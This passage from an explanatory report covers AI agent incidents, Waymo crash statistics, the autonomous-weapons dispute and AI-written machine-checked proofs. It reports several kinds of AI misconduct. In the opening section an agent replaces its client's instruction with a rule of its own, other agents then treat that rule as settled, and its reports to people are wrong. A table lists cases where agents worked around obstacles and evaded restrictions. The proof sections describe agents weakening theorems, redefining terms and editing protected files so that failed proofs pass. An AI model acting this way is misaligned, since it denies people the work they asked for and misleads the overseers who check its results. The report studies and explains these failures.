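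The evidence comes from Kozloski's side. He asked Gemini 4 Neon, a Google model, whether Claude had sabotaged the code, which is a leading question, and Neon also summarised the timeline. Anthropic's Edwin Arbus denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage anyone's work. RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* reports that he attributed some of the complaints to excessive caution, in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it made up during a long task. He said this also happens in Anthropic's own work.

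If the timeline is accurate, both explanations describe the same fault but attribute it to different causes. An agent replaced its client's instruction with a rule of its own, and other agents then treated that rule as settled. Claude's reports to people during this time were wrong, so those who could have corrected it didn't know they needed to.

### What went wrong in each case

| Incident | Main fault | What let it take effect |
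|---|---|---|
| Replit database | ignored a clear rule | agent could change live data |
| Police tip | incomplete instruction | real forms within reach |
| Repeated form submission | wrong inference about the next page | real forms within reach |
| University server, paid data | worked around an obstacle | weak protection on the websites |
| Shortened links | evaded a restriction | limit checked only the length of the address |
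| Break-ins during security tests | false premise, then wrong inference and recklessness | test environment connected to the internet |
| Keeper's preferences | replaced an instruction with its own rule | no human approval for the deletion |

Other readers might sort some of these cases differently. Whether a model misunderstood a rule or ignored it depends partly on its motives, and Anthropic warns that a model's own explanations don't reliably establish those.

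These inference errors have little in common with those in the logic experiments, where the problem contained every fact the model needed. Here, the models were wrong about facts such as whether a computer was real or whether another page would follow. A model could reason correctly from the false premise that it was in a simulation and still break into a real company. This also helps explain how systems that prove famous theorems can make such mistakes, because a theorem's premises are all written down and nothing outside them can make the proof wrong.

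The table also shows where formal rules could help. "No writes to the live database during a freeze" is easy to state precisely, and a runtime monitor could enforce it. "Don't send the police false information" is much harder to specify and enforce, because a program would need a way to determine which information is false.

### Waymo's crash record

Self-driving cars have what these case reports lack, a count of both failures and use. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. American regulators require it to report every crash in which anyone is allegedly hurt or an airbag opens. Waymo compares its totals with what average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its published percentages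 imply these numbers:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, so luck could have played a part. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. Even at the top of that range, Waymo would have had 85% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, if the human figure is right.

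The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes made up nearly half of the injury crashes that remained. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them, and even a careful driver cannot always avoid being hit from behind.

Waymo's cars haven't yet driven far enough for a useful comparison of deaths. At the national average, human drivers would be involved in roughly three deaths over 271 million miles, so the company doesn't report deaths as a separate category. People have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars, such as one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding driver hit a row of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo.

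### Objections to the comparison

The human crash rate is the most disputed part of the calculation, because people don't report every crash to the police. Waymo assumes that police records miss 32% of injury crashes and raises the human rate to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% to 74%. The figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries don't include this correction, so the objection doesn't apply to them.

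The human rate also varies much more between cities than Waymo's does. Human drivers have 6.7 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, after Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive. Waymo's rates in the five areas range only from 0.52 to 0.86. A mistake in the San Francisco benchmark could therefore change the overall percentage a lot. But even if human drivers in San Francisco had the same injury crash rate as those in Phoenix, Waymo's rate in San Francisco would still be about two-thirds lower than theirs.

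Critics also point out that a robotaxi has no driver to injure and sometimes carries nobody. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags open in an empty car too. The drop in airbag crashes is about as large as the drop in injuries, which supports Waymo's reply.

The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety raised a different objection, quoted by The Verge Today, that Waymo's total at the time was only 0.004% of the roughly 3.2 trillion miles Americans drove in 2023. This fails as a statistical argument because the precision of a crash rate depends on the number of crashes observed, not on the share of all driving sampled. It makes more sense as a warning about conditions the sample leaves out. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, covers only cities with little snow, and doesn't adjust for the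 time of day.

Average human drivers may also be too low a standard, since they include drunk and distracted people and those in old cars. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that compared Waymo's cars with recent models driven by people. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims, nearly the same as the 92% reduction relative to drivers in general. Waymo's researchers developed most of the method themselves, including in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues), a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles. But Waymo publishes its crash lists and mileage, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

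The hardest problem to fix is that the cars' software keeps changing. Waymo pools the miles from all versions because splitting them would leave too few for each, so the record can't show whether the latest update made the cars less safe. Waymo also tests each version before release and sets out its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

### What recalls add to the crash figures

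An average can also hide a fault that every car shares. In December 2023, a Waymo in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle, because the software wrongly predicted how the truck would move. A few minutes later, a second Waymo hit the same truck. Two human drivers would probably not have made the same unusual mistake within minutes of each other. Waymo issued a recall and updated the software on all 444 of its cars.

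Waymo has since issued at least three more recalls, one after a car hit a utility pole, one after several cars hit gates and chains, and one in December 2025 after cars drove past stopped school buses. Austin's school district had counted about twenty such school bus violations that autumn, some of them after Waymo had installed an update meant to prevent them. Nobody was hurt, so the violations don't appear in the crash figures, even though passing a school bus while children are crossing is dangerous. Shared software also has an advantage, because one successful update fixes every car.

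Despite these faults, Waymo has earned a fair amount of trust without anyone proving that its neural networks drive safely. It could do this because it limited where the cars drive, injury crashes are frequent enough to count, outsiders can usually tell when one has happened, and the cars can be compared with human drivers. The cars can also send a remote worker a request for information in confusing situations. An office agent with access to email, databases and the open web has no such limits, and usually nobody knows how many harmful mistakes a human would have made in its place.

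### The dispute over autonomous weapons

In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of its models. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's involvement. In a February statement, Amodei wrote that such weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that today's frontier systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He also wrote that the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work together on making the systems more reliable.

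Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department wanted neither autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement nor mass surveillance, which he noted was illegal. The Pentagon objected to a private supplier deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged the decision in court.

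Neither side published measurements of how often a Claude model would choose a wrong target. Anthropic's evidence was mainly its knowledge of its own models. The incidents it disclosed later in the year are consistent with its judgement, particularly those in which models mistook real systems for simulated ones, but they happened in computer tests and don't give an error rate for weapons. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in appearing careful, although the dispute put government business at risk.

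The Pentagon relied on law and existing policy. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, and it allows fully autonomous weapons after a review by senior officials. Parnell's denial was therefore about the Pentagon's intentions at the time. Anthropic wanted a contract that would still bind the Pentagon if those intentions changed, so the two could fail to agree even if both were sincere.

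Human Rights Watch opposes autonomous weapons mainly for reasons that better engineering would not remove. In its 2025 report *A Hazard to Human Rights*, it argues that a machine can't understand the value of a human life, and that treating people as data to be processed violates their dignity. It also expects an accountability gap, because courts would struggle to hold a commander or programmer responsible for an attack that neither chose or could foresee. It relies on legal and moral argument rather than failure rates. It also doubts that machines can judge whether an attack is proportionate, and test results could in principle change the debate on that point.

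Supporters of autonomous weapons answer that soldiers kill civilians by mistake too, and that a machine might do so less often. Waymo's figures support that argument for driving, but it would be much harder to test in war. An enemy changes its methods to fool the weapon, so results from one month may not apply to the next. The two sides may disagree about who was a civilian. Police officers and injured people report crashes independently of Waymo, but an army often can't examine a distant target after firing at it, so it may never learn that the weapon hit the wrong one.

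## Trials of AI systems that write machine-checked proofs

Someone who asks an AI system for a machine-checked proof usually learns quickly and with little effort whether an attempt failed. This makes proof writing an unusually good task for a capable but unreliable model.

### How a model and a checker work together

Suppose a researcher wants a proof that the insertion step of the sorting routine makes a list one item longer. She writes this statement in Lean and leaves the proof blank. The model proposes a proof by induction on the list, followed by simplification. Lean runs these instructions but can't complete the proof, and it returns an error message showing the part still unproved, which contains the condition "if x is at most a". The model then adds an instruction to treat separately the cases where this condition is true and where it is false. Lean can then build a complete proof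 from basic logical rules, and its kernel checks every step. If a step were wrong, the kernel would reject the proof and the model would try again.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calls writing machine-checked proofs one of the best applications of language models. A model that loses track of what order 2,048 people are in will make mistakes in proofs too, but the checker catches them.

How strict the checker must be depends on how often the model is right. If a share p of attempts is correct, and a wrong attempt passes with probability f, then the share of accepted attempts that are wrong is

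*(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f).*

Suppose that on a hard problem, one attempt in 10,000 is correct. If a set of tests passes one wrong attempt in 1,000, 91% of the accepted attempts are wrong. If it passes one wrong attempt in a million, about 1% are wrong. A sound kernel never passes a wrong proof, so every accepted proof is correct, however rare correct attempts are.

Developers can also use accepted proofs to improve the model. They have it try to prove thousands of statements, then adjust its weights to make attempts like those the kernel accepted more likely. Nobody has to grade the answers by hand, but this training rewards any attempt that passes, including one that relies on a trick.

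### Passing the check without proving the statement

Lean lets users add their own notation, proof commands and axioms. *AXLE* (2026), a paper on an online service for checking Lean proofs, warns that a file can therefore compile without proving the intended statement. The simplest trick is to declare the theorem as an axiom instead of proving it. AXLE's proof checker rejects proofs that use any axiom other than the three standard ones in Lean's library.

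Other tricks do not change the axioms. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, gives the example of a theorem that some number is the greatest in a set. If an agent redefines "greatest" to mean only "in the set", the theorem looks the same but becomes trivial.

A subtler case came up during the development of Vero, a test of verified programming. An agent had to write a function that finds the length of the shortest route through a network, and prove it correct. It defined the function as "the length of the shortest route, if there is one", which made the proof trivial, and attached an ordinary algorithm for the computer to run instead. The algorithm gave the right answer on all 20,440 networks tested, but the proof did not cover it. Vero's grading software now rejects any submission that uses this mechanism.

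Agents also change the theorem when they get stuck. Rinard, a computer scientist at MIT, had Claude Code write a compiler with correctness proofs. He reports in *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026) that on hard proofs, the agent sometimes weakened the conclusion, added assumptions, or left parts unproved and argued that this was acceptable. The kernel can't prevent changes to the statement, so someone has to keep the statement where the agent can't edit it, or compare it with the original afterwards.

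### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, after about six weeks of work with Claude. The proof consisted of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that both the statement and the proof were correct.

The statement was the easier part, because Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, already contained it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it the year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Nobody had a proof then, so the definitions could not have been chosen to suit one. The checkers confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement.

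Andrew Sutherland at MIT compiled every file and confirmed that the main theorems used only the three standard axioms. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), two independent checkers also accepted the proof, nanoda in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that someone rebuilt the proof on an isolated computer and got an identical file of more than 61.5 billion bytes.

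A version of 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, followed on November 25. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo confirmed both versions by computer.

Understanding the proof is taking longer. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) that he did not understand it yet, but that the computer was far pickier than he was. Alpöge has not mastered all of the mathematics either. This is a loss for mathematicians, who read proofs to learn why something is true, but it shows that people can trust a result from an unreliable author before anyone understands it.

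The same method works for theorems that people have already proved. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that an internal Anthropic model translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, after several earlier attempts had failed. Anthropic had expected the job to take years.

### What independent kernels add

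All this assumes that the kernel is sound, but in 2026 it was not always sound. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. It relied on a flaw in how the kernel handled certain nested data types. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they released a fix within an hour of his report.

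An independent kernel is a second program, usually in another programming language, that checks the same proof from scratch. If two programmers make unrelated mistakes, a faulty proof that passes one program will probably fail in the other. But the false Collatz proof also passed the independent kernel nanoda, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* *The Lean Language Reference*, from Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, explains that nanoda did not have the same bug. Kumar's proof also exploited a different bug in nanoda.

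The file in this case used two unrelated mistakes, whereas the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed together because their programmers had made similar ones. Independent kernels protect well against accidental errors, but someone who wants a false proof accepted can look for a flaw in each. A model rewarded for passing the check might also find such flaws, without any intention to deceive. AI systems are already good at finding them. In July, Patrick Hulin discovered another kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described yet another bug in Lean, which made a very short false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appear valid.

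Verified checkers offer better protection. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the programs that accepted the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The communities also ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof with no executable code, so nothing in Alpöge's files could interfere with the checkers. These measures rule out the tricks that worked in July, though the checkers still depend on the hardware and on the compiler that translated them.

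*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a wager on whether, within a year, an incorrect Lean proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI. Kumar's incorrect proof did not survive such scrutiny, because anyone who examined it, including Claude, could see that it cheated.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, only some with machine-checked proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that a typical result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results, so the model made publishable progress on roughly one problem in eleven.

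About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives 42%, counting main results instead of papers. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one had invalidated its central argument and a construction that the other two used. It also revised 14 others, correcting some of their proofs and claims, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports.

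Experts had only begun to read the papers, so the small number of withdrawals, three out of 722, can't be taken as an error rate. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the papers in his field and found seven relevant. One of those seven had a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Without those, outsiders can't tell which kinds of problem the model handles reliably.

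Alex Townsend of Cornell University said that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. Human referees have to check the other papers, and they are much slower than the kernel. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that in September, OpenAI's model took 88 hours to solve a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns equations for fluid flow, and that translating the solution into Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours.

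### Programs, one function at a time

Verifying programs was harder for AI systems than these results suggest. On the 2025 vericoding benchmark, where models write short programs with proofs, at least one of the nine models that Bursuc and colleagues tested solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, but only 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Dafny's solver does most of the proving, whereas in Lean a model usually has to write much more of the proof itself. These figures are now largely outdated.

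*WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches. The system also had to deal with loops. Proving a loop correct requires an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. If a loop adds up a month's invoices, the invariant might be that the running total equals the sum of the invoices read so far. Once the loop has read them all, the running total must be the sum for the month.

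In one version of WybeCoder, a model writes the program and its invariants together. A solver then tries to prove that each pass through a loop preserves the invariants, and other agents work in Lean on whatever the solver can't prove. If an agent concludes that its part is unprovable, it requests a change to the program. A simpler version did best. It used 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with up to 32 turns and access to Lean's error messages, and solved 74% of the tasks in Verina, a set of 189 small programming problems. Gloeckle and colleagues compare their results with an earlier score of 18%.

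Some of Verina's specifications contain the solution. For example, the specification for a program that counts the numbers below a threshold includes a formula that does the counting, so a model can copy it. Gloeckle and colleagues told their models to write an ordinary loop instead and used another language model to enforce the rule. They note that the company Harmonic reported 96.8% on Verina in 2025 without a control for such copying, so they consider it unclear how much of that score reflects real progress.

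By October 2026, AI systems could prove individual functions correct with little difficulty. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports Lean proofs of every theorem in VeriContest, a benchmark of programming problems. Agents took a median of three minutes per proof, at a cost of about a dollar each. Even Haiku 5.5, a small model, proved the ten theorems that had cost the most. According to the paper, these results may not carry over to customers' software, where people have to write the specifications from scratch.

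### Vero: specifying a bank ledger

Real programs consist of many interdependent functions, so Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 43 whole multi-file repositories in *Vero*. They translated 30 from Python and 13 from languages designed for verification. Together, the repositories contain 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove.

Their introductory example is a bank ledger with three functions. The function createAccount takes an account number and a ledger and returns a new ledger. The function accountExists returns true or false, and getBalance returns either a balance or nothing. One specification, rewritten here in ordinary notation, has three lines:

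1. *For every account number id and every ledger L,*
2. *if accountExists(id, L) = false,*
3. *then getBalance(id, createAccount(id, L)) = some 0.*

Line 1 applies the claim to every possible account number and ledger, whereas a test could try only a few. Line 2 limits the claim to accounts that don't exist yet. Otherwise, opening an existing account again would have to reset its balance to zero. Line 3 creates the account, looks up its balance in the new ledger, and requires the result to be 0. The word "some" means that getBalance found an account instead of returning nothing.

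The specification applies to any set of functions of the right types, so the researchers can use it for their own program or an agent's. A theorem that the chosen program meets the specification appears below it, with a placeholder where the agent has to write the proof.

This one specification still permits very bad programs. If createAccount deleted every other customer's account, all three lines would hold. They would also hold if accountExists always returned true, because the condition in line 2 would never apply. A usable ledger needs further specifications to rule out such programs, so Ye and colleagues counted a repository as solved only if an agent proved every specification.

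### Vero: what the agents solved

Each agent had 90 minutes per repository and full access to Lean. In one mode it wrote both the code and the proofs, and in the other it received working code and wrote only the proofs.

| Agent | Repositories solved, own code | Repositories solved, given code | Specifications proved, own code | Cost per solved repository, own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 27 | 25 | 87% | $106 |
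| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 | 60% | $248 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | 6 | 65% | $464 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 | 47% | $317 |

If GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort had an independent 87% chance of proving each specification, it would complete a repository of average size, 63 specifications, about once in 5,000 attempts. It completed 27 of 43 repositories, so its failures must be concentrated in certain repositories. Raising the effort from medium to extra-high tripled the cost, based partly on estimates, but increased the number of completed repositories from 2 to 27, because a few more proofs were often enough to finish a repository.

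No agent solved the remaining ten repositories in either mode, and different agents tended to fail in the same places. One of the ten, a "piggy bank" program that holds money on a blockchain, has 23 specifications. All eight combinations of agent and mode proved the same 17 and failed the same six. The 17 each concern a single action, such as the rule that inserting a negative amount must fail, while the other six concern every state the blockchain can reach. One of the six requires that, once no actions are pending, the program's recorded balance match the money it holds.

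To prove this, an agent has to find an invariant that is true at the start and that every permitted action preserves. The agent may have to strengthen the original claim before the induction works, so checking each action against that claim isn't enough. Agents that solved a repository usually proved general facts once and reused them across many specifications, while agents that failed often kept working on one specification at a time.

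They also rarely reconsidered their code. In an algebra repository, Claude Opus 4.8 had written its own version of a function and needed to prove that it matched the reference version. Sixteen of its 76 draft files contain attempts at this proof. It could have copied the reference definition, which would have made the proof trivial.

In other cases, the freedom to write the code let agents choose programs that were easy to prove correct but too slow to be useful. One task was to assign workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The reference program uses an efficient but complicated method. Three of the four agents instead wrote programs that try every possible assignment, and with 20 workers and 20 jobs there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them. The specifications did not limit running time.

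Vero may be less difficult for the stronger models now available than it was for these four. Lwin gave newer models 100 proof tasks from real repositories, a subset of the benchmark VeriSoftBench. Without special tools, GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort completed 93 and Claude Opus 5 at extra-high effort completed all 100. Gemini 3 Pro had completed 65 in an earlier test. Each task requires proving one theorem, so the tasks don't test whether an agent can organise a whole repository. GPT-6 Astra has completed a larger project in Lwin's framework, with 28,600 lines in 233 files, but a person gave it strategic advice.

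### Labour and cost

Before language models, verifying even a small operating system took many years of work. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), a summary of Kleppmann's essay, gives the example of seL4, whose 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives a ratio of eight to one for the verified C compiler CompCert.

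In 2026, one expert directing several agents translated CompCert and its proofs from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. According to *CompCert4Lean* (2026), only three of the expert's 1,071 messages to the agents gave technical direction, and nearly 90% were about workflow and coordination. This result doesn't establish how long it would take to verify a new compiler, because the agents could follow proofs that people had already worked out.

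Rinard's compiler, Axon, is closer to a fair test. Claude Code wrote it from scratch in 34 days under his supervision, and he didn't read the verified code. The agent spent nearly all of its time searching for proofs, and a negligible share on everything else, including writing optimisations and running tests.

A borrow checker rejects programs that could misuse references to data. The work on the borrow checker for Move, a language for blockchain programs, produced 39,000 lines in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months by hand. The time saved depends on that estimate, since nobody did the same job by hand for comparison.

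Encryption code is a popular target for verification because it is short and mistakes in it can do serious harm. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes agents that proved about 5,100 theorems in 125,000 lines. Their proofs were longer than a person's would have been, and models still tried to cheat.

According to press reports, Google DeepMind's proofs about Signal's encryption library took half a day and cost less than $500. Those figures are hard to compare with the others unless they include the work of describing the hardware and the operating system in Lean. They also cover only one library. A separate programme, the Beneficial AI Foundation's Signal Shot, aims to verify all of Signal's messaging software, according to *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026).

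In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) used agents to choose what to verify, write the specifications and prove them, with almost no human labour. The agents produced more than 1,200 theorems about three existing programs and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. The bugs are better evidence of usefulness than the number of theorems, because agents that write their own specifications can easily produce many trivial theorems.

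### Using the old program as the specification

One way to avoid writing a specification is to start from a program that already works. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, asked agents to make programs faster and prove that the results stayed the same. If f is the old function and f′ the new one, the agent has to prove that

*f(x) = f′(x) for every input x.*

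The agent can't gain speed by dropping a feature or memorising the answers to the tests, because the proof covers every input. Both are real risks when programs are checked with tests instead. Ye, Ghai and colleagues cite an audit that found correctness failures in 39.5% of the graphics-chip programs that an automatic optimiser had accepted.

The agents produced faster, proved versions of 156 of the 189 reference programs in Verina. One of the original programs finds the longest rising sequence in a list by trying every combination. The agents' version stores intermediate results in a table and runs more than 4,000 times as fast. Most gains were much smaller, and the median speed-up was about 12%.

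The team also had agents translate 17 applications from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean and optimise them. The agents proved 92 rewrites equivalent to the Lean code they replaced. These rewrites made 47 of 51 typical uses faster, and the average speedup over all 51 was about 12%. Only tests checked the Lean translations against the original programs, so translation errors could remain. An equivalent rewrite also keeps any bugs in the code it replaces.

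This approach would suit the assignment problem in Vero. An engineer could keep the slow program, which tries every assignment, as the specification and have an agent prove that a fast program always gives the same result.

### Why success in mathematics carries over only partly

A mathematician can choose any open problem and ignore failed attempts. OpenAI's model left most of its 4,000 problems unsolved, and the successes were still valuable. But a company that needs a payment system can't replace it with a different program that was easier to verify. It also needs every important property proved, since a bug that loses money may violate the only property left unproved.

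The statements also differ. The Riemann hypothesis needed one definition, which experts had written in advance and many people could inspect, while Vero needed thousands. Ye, Lou and colleagues reviewed them all by hand, but agents still helped to expose 38 defective ones before the final test. In one case, one specification required a program to accept the character "=" and another required it to reject it, and the agent proved that no program could satisfy both. Such a proof can reveal a contradiction, but a specification that is merely too weak may go unnoticed, like the one that allows the ledger to delete other customers' accounts.

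De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes an AI system that converted the compression program zlib to Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for files of up to about a gigabyte. A program that didn't compress anything could meet the same requirement. The theorem also doesn't show that the program can open files compressed by other software, so the developers still needed zlib's ordinary tests, which the Lean version passed.

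A program, unlike a proof about prime numbers, can also fail because of the computer it runs on. In Rinard's compiler, the code stored values in a processor register called x18, which Apple's operating system reserves for itself. An ordinary test found the error, but a correctness proof could easily have missed it because the mathematical model described the processor and not the operating system's rules.

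Finally, unlike a theorem, a program keeps changing after it has been proved correct, so its proof may need updating. Vero didn't test whether agents can do this, and it left out most programs in which several processes run at once. Rinard's experience suggests that maintenance matters, because Claude Code added features faster than it could prove them correct, leaving the compiler unverified for most of its 34 days of development.

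## Audits of specifications and verified software

A program can fail its users even after a checker has accepted its proof. The specification may be wrong or nearly empty, or the unverified code around the program may contain bugs. The proof may also assume something false about the compiler, the hardware or the users, and the checker itself may have a flaw. Auditors have found examples of all these problems, both in benchmarks for AI systems and in working software.

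### Wrong specifications in CLEVER

CLEVER, a benchmark from 2025, has 161 small programming problems, each with an English description and a human-written Lean specification. A model first writes its own specification from the description and proves it equivalent to the benchmark's. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the benchmark's specification. In the original tests, no system completed both parts on more than one problem.

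*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested three agents on the CLEVER problems, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the open model Kimi K2.5. Under CLEVER's own criterion, Claude succeeded on 59 problems, GPT-5.4 on 56 and Kimi on 35. Part of the gain over the original tests came from more time, since those tests allowed ten minutes and the new ones at least an hour.

The agents could also report that a task was impossible if they gave an argument or a counterexample. They did this so often that it cast doubt on the benchmark. Sosso and colleagues merged Claude's verdicts into a list of 80 faulty specifications and sent every finding to CLEVER's creators, who accepted them all. GPT-5.4 and Kimi, whose verdicts were not used to make the list, supported nearly all of it. An earlier check by other researchers, which tested the specifications on generated inputs, had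 flagged only 18 problems.

One faulty specification concerns a program that computes the remainder of 2ⁿ divided by p. In simplified form, it reads:

*for every n and p: p > 0, and f(n, p) is the remainder of 2ⁿ divided by p.*

No program can meet this. The specification covers every p, including p = 0, and there the claim "p > 0" is false whatever the program returns. Its author meant the condition to limit the inputs:

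*for every n and p: if p > 0, then f(n, p) is the remainder of 2ⁿ divided by p.*

Fifteen of the 80 specifications contain this kind of mistake, an "and" where an "if" belongs. Another twelve lack a pair of brackets. In a problem about removing vowels from a text, the missing brackets make the rule about keeping consonants apply only to letters already in the output. A program that deletes the whole text therefore passes, like the sorting routine that always returns an empty list.

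Mistakes in writing Lean account for 48 of the faulty specifications. Most of the others misstate the task. For example, the specification of the median requires the midpoint between the smallest and largest numbers when a list has even length. For 1, 2, 3 and 10, that midpoint is 5.5, but the median is 2.5.

### Proofs of the wrong thing

As in Vero, a specification that is too weak is harder to notice than an impossible one. Claude proved 104 programs correct against CLEVER's specifications, but 34 of those specifications were faulty. GPT-5.4 proved 105 programs correct, 33 of them against faulty specifications. So about a third of the accepted proofs showed only that a program met a faulty specification, although the kernel checked every proof correctly. Some of these programs may still match their descriptions, since a correct program can also meet a specification that is too weak.

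Claude completed the proof in 13 of the 17 cases where the specification had left something out, but in only 21 of the 64 cases with other kinds of fault. These counts are approximate because Sosso and colleagues inferred from the type of fault whether a specification was too weak. But they fit the overall pattern, in which attempts to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the faulty specifications. Comparing two specifications of the same problem exposed most of them.

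### When a description has two fair readings

The comparison can reject a specification that fits the English description. One problem is to return the positive numbers in a list. CLEVER's specification allows them in any order, while Claude's required the original order. Given the list 3, −1, 2, a program that returns 2, 3 meets CLEVER's specification but not Claude's, so nobody can prove the two equivalent. The English description doesn't settle which is right, but CLEVER counts Claude's version as a failure.

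Sosso and colleagues found 13 problems where CLEVER's specification was sound but none of Claude's fair readings matched it. To get more matches, they gave Claude better instructions. This raised the number of valid specifications it wrote from 147 to 157, but the number it could prove equivalent to CLEVER's fell from 59 to 56. They then asked Claude for every reasonable reading of the 105 problems still without a match. It wrote 290 specifications, and 15 of them matched.

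The results look very different when the agents work from their own specifications:

| Agent | Valid specification written | Proved equivalent to CLEVER's | Full success, CLEVER's criterion | Full success, own valid specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 159 of 161 | 67 | 59 | 151 of 157 |
| GPT-5.4 | 150 of 161 | 60 | 56 | 142 of 157 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 140 of 161 | 46 | 35 | 118 of 157 |

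The last column leaves out four problems that no agent could solve because of defects in the fixed parts of the benchmark. One would have required proving the Collatz conjecture. The column is less certain than the one before it because the agents themselves judged which specifications were valid. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's judgements and found them sound.

A proof of equivalence can also succeed when it shouldn't. If P is one specification and Q the other, CLEVER asks for a proof that

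*for every program f: f meets P on all inputs if and only if f meets Q on all inputs.*

If no program meets either specification, both sides are false for every f and the statement is true. The faulty remainder specification is therefore "equivalent" to one that requires 1 = 2. Claude proved two such empty equivalences. To rule them out, a benchmark can require that P and Q agree on each input separately, or require a program that meets each specification.

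### Passing the check without doing the task

Claude's empty equivalences came from a gap in the scoring, whereas Kimi, in early runs, often broke the rules by editing parts of the file it wasn't allowed to change. For example, it added an assumption to the theorem it was supposed to prove, or rewrote the specification, which made some failed attempts look like successes. Sosso and colleagues wrote software that compares the finished file with the original, restores any protected text that was changed, and checks for new axioms. The software then reports any violations to the agent and lets it continue, up to three times.

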